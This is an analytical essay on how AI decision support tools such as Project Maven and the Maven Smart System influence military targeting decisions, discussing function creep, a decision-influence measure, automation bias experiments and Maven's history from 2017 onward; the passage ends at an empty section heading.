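# How military support software comes to shape decisions to use force

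## What separates a support tool from a weapon?

Armed forces buy artificial intelligence (AI) for many of the same reasons as other large organizations. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) surveys these uses. The US Air Force is developing maintenance forecasts through a program called PANDA (Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant). The US Department of Defense has GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching its own policies, which are more than a hundred times as long as *War and Peace*. The German armed forces use iFinder, which searches internal documents and answers questions through a chatbot. Back-office AI is AI bought for support work, namely supply, maintenance, readiness, budgeting, translation, intelligence sorting and staff paperwork, and none of it counts as a weapon.

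Some military support software can inform decisions to use force. For example, software that sorts surveillance video can provide the information an officer uses to pick a target. People disagree about how much such software changes what officers decide, whether anyone meant it to, and which legal checks apply. Part of the disagreement comes from loosely used terms.

### The targeting cycle

Most attacks result from a long staff process called the targeting cycle. Doctrine varies by country, but *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condenses published doctrines into four phases. Commanders first set the goals. Staff then identify targets, put them on lists and match each with a suitable means of attack. In the third phase, forces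 locate the people or objects and attack them, and in the fourth, staff assess whether the attack succeeded. In real operations, the phases feed back into one another and sometimes run at once. The attack happens only in the third phase, but the decision to use force can begin in any of the first three.

A supply forecast belongs, if anywhere, in the first phase, because a commander who learns that the artillery will run out of shells in two days may set more modest goals. This is the most speculative of the placements, since Blanchard and Bruun judge AI support for goal-setting to be more an aspiration than a practice. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) proposes software that would forecast ammunition needs from the planned targets, the pace of operations and the enemy's situation. The software would extend the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that displays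 fused military data and supports targeting and command in the US armed forces. The paper chooses Maven because it already holds the targets. The proposal covers only how planned targets affect the need for shells, so the idea that the stock of shells could affect the choice of goals is an inference.

A video-labelling model works in the second phase. It marks a shape in drone footage and labels it with a word such as "vehicle". Project Maven, a Pentagon program, began with this task. Before a labelled vehicle can become a target, someone has to nominate it, or put it forward as a candidate for attack. Software can do this too. Blanchard and Bruun describe reported systems that flag a person as a potential target because the person's daily movements and contacts resemble those of existing suspects. Two tools can therefore belong to the same phase even though one is much closer to the strike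 than the other.

A strike-planning aid illustrates the third phase. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical analyst who has picked a target from a ranked list and asked the software for ways to hit it. New intelligence then indicates that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the forces already in place. The software returns one, along with a new estimate of the harm to civilians and a warning that the available munition has a larger blast radius. The commander and a military lawyer must now weigh the target's escape against the extra harm to civilians, using numbers the software produced.

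A damage-assessment tool is used in the fourth phase, after the bombs have fallen, but it can still influence later strikes because the cycle repeats. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how US air planners use reports from one day's missions to draw up the next target list. If the software wrongly reports that a bridge is still standing, planners could send aircraft back to it.

### Advice and execution

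Militaries have used decision support software since the 1970s, and much of it does ordinary arithmetic. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always returns the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems add models that learn patterns from large datasets.

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action, but leaves the action to a person. The labelling model describes, the ammunition forecast predicts, and the strike planner recommends. One product may do all of these or only one. Nadibaidze and colleagues keep the word "support" because everyone else uses it, but they point out that it assumes the software helps the human decision-maker, and whether it does is in question.

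An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun find two main differences between these weapons and decision support. First, the weapon operates only in the execution phase, whereas decision support can be used throughout the cycle. Second, the weapon carries out a decision that people made beforehand in general terms (this type of vehicle, in this area, during these hours), whereas decision support informs a person who must still decide the particular case.

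If a decision support system mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, it puts a false entry on a screen, and nobody on the bus is harmed unless a person believes the entry and acts on it. An autonomous weapon that makes the same mistake attacks the bus unless something stops it. The weapon's user therefore has to foresee and limit what it will do after activation, while the support system's user has to be able to notice and reject a bad output.

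The same equipment can be a support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on its setting. The US Patriot air defense system, for example, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine which of the two a system is, as well as its design. They add that an operator who passively approves every recommendation effectively turns a support system into an autonomous weapon, even if no setting changes.

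That second route matters more for back-office AI. Patriot is clearly a weapon in either mode, and when a crew selects auto-fire, others can check that choice. An analyst can gradually stop reading the files behind the recommendations without ever choosing to, while the formal procedure looks the same as before.

Whether software is labeled a support tool or a weapon also has legal consequences. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to conduct a weapons review, which checks whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare can be used lawfully before it is used. How far this requirement applies to decision support software remains unsettled.

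### Function creep and planned expansion

A tool can be put to a new use without any change to its code or name. This is usually called function creep. In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Koops (2021) observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but no one had written a paper on the concept itself. Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system.

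In this definition, "proper activity" presupposes that the system had a job people could name. The change is transformative because the system ends up doing a different kind of thing, and imperceptible because each step looked like a little more of the same. For example, a labelling model might first mark vehicles, then mark military vehicles, then sort the military vehicles by importance. No single step seems to need discussion, but by the end the model is ranking targets. Koops holds that this sort of change only looks linear. It is contestable because a qualitative change took place without the debate it called for.

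For military purchases, a narrower definition of function creep is easier to check against documents. Function creep occurs when a system spreads to purposes beyond the one its buyers approved, without a new decision on those purposes. If the founding memo already mentions strikes, later use in strikes is planned expansion, however slowly it happens. It is also not creep if an official with the authority to do so approves a targeting role in the third year, even if the decision is a bad one. Secrecy makes creep hard to establish from outside, since outsiders can't tell an unpublished approval from the absence of one.

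Some critics think the notion of function creep is misleading. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz argues that algorithmic systems "are built to be repurposed", so new uses are normal and calling them creep wrongly treats them as exceptions. On this view, Koops's remedy, which is to reassess a system regularly and argue openly for any change, relies too heavily on the idea that someone can settle what a system is for. In Kornweitz's main case, the UN World Food Programme announced a partnership with Palantir to streamline its deliveries, and Red Crescent workers in Syria feared reprisals from the Assad government, which might suspect them of passing data to American agencies. According to the World Food Programme, Palantir had no access to the personal data, but the possibility that the data could be put to another use was enough to endanger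 people.

Kornweitz is right that flexibility is a selling point of these products, but that doesn't mean every later use was planned. A company that builds a platform for any kind of data has not decided that an army should use it to pick targets, and neither has the office that bought it for maintenance records. The objection does reveal a problem with the word "approved". If a contract describes the purpose as "data integration", almost any use falls within it, so almost nothing would count as creep under the test.

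It also matters whether it was the supplier or the military that failed to notice a change in how a tool was used. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) quotes an AI company official whose chief worry was that the company had not validated its model for compiling targeting lists. It also reports that officials at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, learned only afterwards that the military had used its tools to plan the January 3 raid into Venezuela. To the supplier, this use looked as if it went beyond what had been tested, but the planners may have considered it a deliberate choice. A company's surprise is therefore not enough to show that nobody in the military decided.

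### Decision-relevant autonomy

Whether a tool's purpose has changed is a separate question from whether it affects decisions. Officers may ignore a system that their army bought openly for targeting, while a supply forecast that never left the supply office may determine whether an attack goes ahead.

Decision-relevant autonomy is the condition in which a tool not classed as a weapon largely settles, in practice, what people decide about force or escalation. "Largely" makes this a matter of degree, and the degree has a natural measure. Decision influence is how much the probability of an action changes, on the same facts, when the tool's output is yes instead of no:

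decision influence = P(action | same facts, output yes) − P(action | same facts, output no)

Suppose that officers who read identical files order a strike 60 percent of the time after the tool outputs a yes and 55 percent after a no. The tool's influence is five percentage points, which is close to none. If the figures are 90 and 10 percent, its influence is 80 points, and the officers are mostly passing its output along. There is no sharp threshold between the two cases.

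The best evidence for decision-relevant autonomy would be an experiment of this form with real officers and realistic files. Operational logs could also support the claim if they showed people approving outputs that the rest of the file contradicted, or approving outputs faster than anyone could read the file. The claim would be less plausible if officers regularly rejected the tool's mistakes in particular, if a separate team reached the same decisions without the tool, or if the commander had already decided when the output arrived.

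Some facts that people cite in this debate prove less than they seem to. A high approval rate is ambiguous because officers who approve 95 of 100 recommendations may have stopped thinking, or the recommendations may be good ones that they would have reached anyway. A rule that a human must approve every strike doesn't show that the software lacks decision-relevant autonomy, because that kind of autonomy, by definition, occurs with a human in place.

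The formula also leaves out cases that never reach the officer, because it only compares two outputs about a case that does. Rosen and Anderson-Samways raise this concern when they write that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". A commander may scrutinize every entry on a ranked list of 50 and reject half of them, but never hear of the 51st. Measuring that kind of influence would require knowing what analysts would have found and put forward without the tool.

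Nadibaidze and colleagues say that without privileged access, it is difficult to identify the precise role of such a system in a particular use of force. Public sources can often establish that a unit had a tool and used it during an operation. That evidence shows that the tool may have influenced the decision to use force, and sometimes that it probably did, but it does not document the influence.

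### Which system, for which use

Evidence of this sort concerns one tool in one role, which is a good reason to take seriously the central argument of Wood and colleagues, that these debates should avoid the word "AI" as far as possible. In their view, AI is a class of technologies, closer to electricity than to the airplane, and an objection to one system often doesn't apply to another. Face recognition raises worries about ethnic bias. Software that translates and summarizes intercepted Russian speech raises fewer such worries, but it may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Maintenance models learn mostly from aircraft that came back, because an aircraft lost to a catastrophic failure often takes its data with it. A single policy on "military AI" would not fit any of these systems well.

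When a tool moves between offices, the argument also has to account for how people use it. Wood and colleagues concentrate on kinds of system and, for reasons of length, mostly set aside the context of use. They acknowledge in a footnote, however, that an intelligence tool and a target-nominating tool may be equally inaccurate and make the same mistakes, and that the difference lies in what the output is for. A misidentified truck is an error in an intelligence report, but it becomes a candidate for attack when the output is used to nominate targets. A claim about a military tool therefore has to name the software and state who was using it, for what, and when.

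## How can a tool that only advises shape the decision?

Software can affect a decision in at least six ways, even when a person formally makes it. Some of these depend on people trusting the software too much, but most would also affect an officer who distrusts it. In a hypothetical brigade headquarters, staff use separate programs for drone video, planning, supply and mapping.

### Six ways to influence a choice

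A tool that only advises can shape the decision by filtering what people see. The brigade's drones record 400 hours of video a day, and its analysts have time to watch 20. A program picks the 20 hours with the most vehicle movement. The analysts find and report an enemy convoy, but they miss a mortar team that moved on foot, because it appears only in the other 380 hours. They may have judged everything they saw correctly. But the brigade could never have watched all 400 hours, so the program should be compared with the previous way of choosing footage, which may have been a tired sergeant's guess. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hoped-for gain: people hand over technical detail and spend more time on higher-level choices, such as how to comply with the law of war.

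A tool can also limit which options a commander considers. The brigade's planning program generates dozens of ways to stop the convoy and shows the commander the top three: an air strike, an artillery barrage and an ambush. The program ranks plans by how many vehicles they would destroy, so it leaves out blocking the road or waiting a day. The commander rules out artillery because there are houses nearby and chooses the ambush, without having considered whether to attack at all.

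Then the supply program reports that the helicopters don't have enough fuel to carry troops to the ambush site, so the commander switches to the air strike. But a fuel truck arrived an hour ago, and nobody has entered the delivery. Because a statement about what is feasible sounds like a fact, few commanders would question it as they would a recommendation to attack. Such statements are the most direct way back-office AI could affect the use of force without any targeting function. Some software reportedly handles both supply and targeting. According to Project Ploughshares' *AI targeting in Gaza and beyond*, analysts think an Israeli tool called Fire Factory can assess ammunition capacity and allocate targets to crewed jets and drones.

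A tool can also change what is feasible by removing a practical limit. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armies have often left such targets alone because they couldn't find or attack them all. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, worries that software will erode this restraint. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts who identify 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 in a day. Destruction could then grow even if every target was lawful and the software made no mistakes. The argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would be much more restrained without the software.

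A tool's default settings also shape the decision. Suppose a brigade's targeting screen puts every proposed target on the next day's strike list at 6 p.m. unless an officer removes it and types a reason. An officer who leaves at 5:30 to deal with an emergency has, in effect, approved the whole list. If the screen instead required the officer to add each target, the same absence would leave the list empty. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite psychological research in which people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. On the first screen, an officer lets a strike go ahead by doing nothing. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, argues that military personnel under time pressure usually prefer acting to not acting, which would favor the strike on either screen.

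A tool can reduce the time people have to check each target, even if no one orders them to check less. A brigade analyst used to receive six proposed targets a day and spend an hour on each. A new program proposes 60 in the same working day, so each gets six minutes. In an hour, the analyst could call the unit that reported the target, but six minutes is barely enough to read the file. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgment may become "increasingly procedural" when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. Early reports said Israeli officers spent only seconds on each target from a system called Lavender. That would be an extreme case, but Kahn and colleagues think the reports were probably wrong. Software can also save time. If it finds the relevant files in seconds, six minutes may allow as much checking as half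 an hour once did.

The last way a tool can shape the decision is by passing its output to another system that treats it as fact. The brigade's video program labels a truck "rocket launcher" with 60 percent confidence. The map stores the label but drops the percentage. A threat program counts launchers on the map and raises the rating of a nearby village to "high", and the planning program gives priority to strikes in high-threat areas. The commander sees a label, a rating and a plan that seem to support one another, but all three rest on the same uncertain guess. Viveros Álvarez describes a related problem in AI training: when one model generates data to train another, people lose track of what the first has passed to the second.

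Someone could catch the error when one program passes its output to the next. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a check of this kind in Palantir's Target Workbench. AI detects civilians near a target, and users confirm or reject each detection, which can then go into the assessment of likely harm to civilians. A Palantir engineer stressed that the AI informs the decision-makers and does not decide. This could save lives, but users can only review what the software has detected, so if it misses a family in a basement, they have no detection to confirm. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* argues that armed forces must verify targets at every stage, and that some precautions should operate outside the human operator's role.

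### A worked example with 10,000 vehicles

Numbers make filtering and time pressure easier to compare. The action here is nominating a vehicle as a target, and decision influence is again the difference a yes from the tool makes to the probability of nomination.

Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass through an area and 100 of them are hostile. A program flags 90 percent of the hostile vehicles and 2 percent of the other 9,900, which gives 90 true flags and 198 false ones. The program classifies about 98 percent of all vehicles correctly, and a supplier could honestly advertise that figure. But more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong, because harmless vehicles outnumber hostile ones 99 to 1.

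An analyst now reviews the 288 flags and ignores the rest of the traffic. Careful and hurried analysts both accept every true flag, but a careful analyst rejects 80 percent of the false ones, while a hurried analyst rejects only half.

| | Careful analyst | Hurried analyst | No checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flags rejected | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| Hostile vehicles nominated | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless vehicles nominated | about 40 | 99 | 198 |
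| Total nominated | about 130 | 189 | 288 |
| Share of nominations that are wrong | 31% | 52% | 69% |
| Decision influence for a harmless vehicle | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The bottom row is calculated from the chances of nomination with and without a flag. A vehicle without a flag has zero chance of nomination because nobody looks at it. A harmless vehicle with a flag has a 0.2 chance when the analyst is careful and a 0.5 chance when the analyst is in a hurry. The software's influence has therefore more than doubled, although its code and accuracy are the same. A test of the software alone would not have detected any change.

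Even a modest number of flags can force a careful analyst to hurry. Spending five minutes on each of the 288 flags would take 24 hours. If one person has to finish in an eight-hour shift, each flag gets 100 seconds.

For a hostile vehicle, decision influence is 1.0 in every column, because the analyst nominates it if the program flags it and never sees it otherwise. High influence is not necessarily harmful, since it leads the analyst to nominate the 90 hostile vehicles that the program flags, but it also means that nobody looks at the ten it misses. To find any of those ten, someone would have to look at vehicles without flags, for example by reviewing a random sample, because checking the flags more carefully would not reveal them.

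The results also depend on where the brigade uses the program. If 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were hostile, the same hurried analyst would nominate 990 vehicles, and only 9 percent of them would be harmless. An army that tested the program on a busy front line and then moved it to a quiet town would see many more wrong nominations per correct one, even if the software had no fault.

An analyst would probably reject some true flags too. Suppose a distrustful analyst rejects half of all flags without being able to tell the true from the false. That leaves 45 hostile and 99 harmless vehicles, so 69 percent of the nominations are wrong, the same share as with no checking, and the analyst has lost half of the real targets. Rejecting output only improves the list if the reviewer can tell good output from bad. Kahn and colleagues describe a real case of misplaced distrust in which the crew of the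 US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after rejecting the ship's combat system's correct identification of it as a civilian airliner.

### Do people trust the software too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite tendency, rejecting good output because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. Much of the legal and ethical writing on military AI assumes that automation bias will dominate, but recent experiments with military participants give that assumption only limited support.

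*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, challenges it most directly. The researchers built a close replica of a real targeting support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They report "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (abstract reprinted in Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Shereshevsky explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than from the software. More detailed information closed the gap.

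The experiment is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's advice to a colleague's. It is weaker evidence that they check the advice enough, because someone could trust software slightly less than a human analyst and still follow both most of the time. The experiment compared a tool with a person, so it did not measure how much the tool influences decisions. The effect of explanations is also hard to judge on its own, because making people more willing to accept AI recommendations helps only if the recommendations are sound.

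Kahn and colleagues tested how people respond to wrong advice. In May 2025, they gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. In trials with wrong advice, and after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent.

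Cadets also sensibly gave more weight to advisers that had been tested more. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when testing was described as still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain why the cadets did better than the public, but they can't prove it. The public did the task in 2022, three years before the cadets, so timing may also explain some of the difference.

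Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. The paper describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, yet the public sample contains 1,592 of them, about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice (702 people, five trials each, 45 percent with AI). The count may therefore include trials in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer and there was no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues also caution that people who kept their answer may have been confident in it, without particularly distrusting the AI.

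An Australian experiment found no clear influence. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play the gunner of a remote weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger came near friendly troops, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels that imitated object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often participants chose correctly. The researchers had warned participants that the labels might be wrong, and participants could see for themselves what the stranger was holding. With only 81 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

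Advice had much more effect when the question had no visible answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with either a robot or a human adviser for three months in a simulated command center. The cadets then chose how to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. After their adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, 30 cadets (48 percent) changed their choice, and the rate was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed their choice again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original choice. No group answered the question repeatedly without advice, so some of the changes may have come from simply thinking again.

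Senior officers express more caution about AI than we would expect if they deferred to it blindly. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about the use of AI in strategic decisions. Each officer read nine randomly assembled descriptions of an AI technology in a major war and rated their trust in each one. On a scale from zero to one, the highest civilian death toll reduced trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, and full autonomy reduced it by 0.09 compared with a mix of human and machine control. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none.

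Officers also trusted AI slightly more for collecting intelligence than for carrying out strikes, by about 0.07. This is relevant to support software because officers who trust an intelligence tool more may check its output less carefully, even when that output ends up in a strike plan. Lushenko didn't test whether they do. The survey asked officers how much they trusted a technology but gave them no recommendation to accept or reject, and Lushenko acknowledges that it did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

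Earlier results are less reassuring. In a study published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn gave the same aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, from whom Kahn and colleagues drew their public sample. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance leveled off among people who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore make staff trust AI more without making them better at spotting mistakes, though the study did not test courses.

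*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found the largest effects. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, all marked as showing either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or allies. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67.3 percent of the time in an online experiment with 423. Accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent in the second.

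Because the robot's opinion was unrelated to the truth, these results give an unusually direct estimate of how much its advice influenced decisions. People almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed with them (1.2 percent of cases in the laboratory and 2.2 percent online). Subtracting these rates from the rates when it disagreed gives an influence of about 57 percentage points in the laboratory and 65 online.

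The gap between this experiment and the Australian one is probably due largely to what people could check. The Australian gunners could look at the stranger's hands, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. Participants who gave in to the robot had started out 49 percent confident on average, compared with 66 percent for those who held firm. The experiments also used different people and tasks, so this explanation is only an inference. If it is right, many support tools are risky because an officer who reads a fuel forecast or a threat rating usually can't see the evidence behind it without asking another office.

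### How far the experiments resemble staff work

Holbrook and colleagues designed their task to make people uncertain and to make the stakes feel serious, but they say it "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures". The aircraft task and the Australian clips are closer to a gunner's or radar operator's job than to a planner's. Apart from the Israeli personnel, most of the military participants in these behavioral studies were cadets, who did not yet have years of experience reviewing intelligence files.

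Laboratory results could exaggerate the danger, because staff officers have protections that these participants lacked. They can ask for another source, consult a military lawyer or leave a decision until the morning, and several people may see a proposed target before anyone attacks it.

The inaccuracy of the advice, however, may have made participants less likely to defer to it than military users would be. Holbrook's robot did no better than chance, and Kahn and colleagues randomized whether their advice was correct, so participants had good reason to be wary. An army would not keep a tool that was wrong that often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more automation-bias errors when software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An analyst who has seen a program identify 500 trucks correctly may be less prepared for an error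 on the next one than a student who started using the program ten minutes ago.

Two of the studies come closer to military practice. *Black Box Warfare* reproduced the interface of a real system and tested serving personnel on strike decisions. Tossell and colleagues gave cadets three months with an adviser that helped with gathering intelligence, validating targets and analyzing threats, tasks much closer to staff work. But the cadets' final test was a moral dilemma involving millions of deaths rather than a routine file with a mistake in it.

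All of these behavioral experiments also start after the software has done its filtering. Each gives a person a case and some advice, then measures the response. The results provide some evidence about the false flags in the vehicle example but none about the ten hostile vehicles that no one looked at. Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software raised no alert. None of the experiments tested the effect of a missing option, an outdated fuel figure or a guess that came to be treated as fact as it passed through three programs. Any of these could mislead an officer who had no automation bias.

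Procedures could matter more than the operator's psychology. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a headquarters tells its staff to trust a tool more than its accuracy justifies, the resulting errors come from the organization, not from a biased operator. They suggest studying this through experiments with whole teams.

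## How did Project Maven go from labelling video to supporting strikes?

Project Maven is a US Department of Defense program that began in 2017 with software to find objects in drone video. Nine years later, American forces used a platform that grew out of it, the Maven Smart System, to help strike thousands of targets in a war with Iran. Project Maven's work includes training recognition models, and the Maven Smart System displays those models' detections together with other military data.

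Little public information is available about Project Maven because its budget is classified and it has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. Much of what the public knows about its early years comes from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which draws on more than 200 interviews with insiders and opponents. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a detailed review of the book, Kraus (2026) praises its neutrality but wonders whether insiders sometimes gave Manson a selective view.

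### Drone video

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the US military recorded far more drone video than its analysts could watch. Some of it was never reviewed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, wanted AI to review the footage first. To show this was possible, a colleague paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. This impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved Project Maven in April 2017.

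Work's founding memo gave the project a broad purpose, to "accelerate the DOD's integration of big data and machine learning", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead 'Project Maven' Move Within DOD*. Its formal name, the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, referred more directly to warfare. The team belonged to the office of the undersecretary of defense for intelligence and security, and Cukor ran it until late 2021.

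Work wanted AI in the field by the end of 2017, so the team sent its algorithms to special operations troops in Somalia. The troops found the software useless and disconnected it. Kraus recounts that a contractor later helped them get some value from it, and that during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. More than half of Maven's detections were still wrong. A high share of false flags is normal when real targets are rare, as in the example of the 10,000 vehicles, but it meant that someone had to check every detection. The raid also shows that labelling was already close to the use of force, because the software only marked objects in video but its output was reaching troops in the middle of an operation.

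In 2018 Maven spread to more than 60 sites, at least eight of them in Afghanistan. Its algorithms now also processed text, photographs, security-camera footage and video from blimps. Maven had no display of its own, so most users saw its detections in the program they already used to watch drone footage.

### Google leaves and Palantir arrives

Google supplied some of the early algorithms. When its employees discovered this in 2018, more than 3,000 of them signed an open letter of protest and several engineers resigned, as Pigman recounts in *AI at war* (2026). According to the letter, Diane Greene, who then ran Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that the military, once it had the technology, could easily use it to help with those tasks.

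Greene's assurance was so narrow that it could be true even if an officer later picked targets from among the trucks a model had marked in a video, because the model would not itself fly the drone or fire the missile.

Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons, a promise it dropped less than seven years later. According to Kraus, Google's algorithms continued to support operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and another company then maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

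Meanwhile, Cukor wanted to show Maven's detections, maps and other data in one place. In 2018 the project began working on this with several organizations, including Palantir and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. In 2011 Cukor had helped bring Palantir's software to American forces in Afghanistan, where it attracted 250 users in eight weeks. It once showed that US forces had raided the same location at least 20 times. Palantir's prototype largely won out and became the Maven Smart System. One member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life", since the company's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down. CSIS and Kraus both describe Palantir's work on Maven as starting years before 2024, when Pigman says the company arrived. That was the year of its first large contract for the platform.

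### From labels to targets

Project Maven's purpose changed most clearly in 2020, when the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment headquarters, began testing how the Maven Smart System could help directly with targeting. That year, the project also began training models on satellite photographs, because satellites are harder to shoot down or jam than drones.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used the platform to find Russian targets. By May it was frequently sending the Ukrainians packages that often contained a potential target's elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. American officers called these packages "points of interest", to avoid implying that the United States was fighting Russia. On some days the corps sent 70 with Maven's help, and on the busiest day it sent 267.

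This amounted to target nomination, although Ukrainian forces decided what to attack. Ukraine's new HIMARS launchers, which fire GPS-guided missiles, made the packages easier to act on. Kraus does not say how many of the points Ukraine attacked, so the numbers measure only how much information the corps passed on.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon divided the program. In 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery, took over the computer-vision models. The Pentagon's new Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Maven Smart System's licenses and managed its text-based functions. Congress was late passing a full budget that year, which delayed the AI office's share, as Demarest reported in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (2022).

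The division probably explains why the Pentagon ordered in 2026 that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, when Palantir had stated in 2024 that Maven became one at the geospatial agency in 2023. A program of record is a US acquisition program with formal approval and its own place in the defense budget. The earlier status most likely covered only the agency's part of the program, not the whole platform. A Pentagon official declined to tell reporters how the two changes differed, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026).

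### Larger contracts and language models

In May 2024, the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the contract would extend the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as transport. A year later, the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, citing growing demand. Both figures are limits on what the Pentagon may order, so neither shows what it has spent. For fiscal year 2027, it asked Congress for $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a companion platform, the Joint Fires Network.

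NATO acquired its own version of Maven in the spring of 2025, and Poland signed a contract for Maven in November 2026, according to *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that from October 1, 2026, authorized personnel at every level of the US Marine Corps commands covered by the service's license could open accounts.

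Language models extended Maven's software from describing what was in a picture to helping to recommend what to do. In November 2024 Palantir announced a partnership with Anthropic to put its Claude models on classified networks, and Claude went on to power the Maven Smart System's language features. Users can ask the system questions in ordinary English and analyze documents they upload. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the geospatial agency, told Manson that such models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and help develop possible courses of action.

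An anonymous official at the agency told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS repeats the estimate but gives neither a starting point nor an error rate, so it's hard to know what became faster or whether the results stayed as good. A contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026 made Claude's future in the system uncertain.

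### The memo of March 2026

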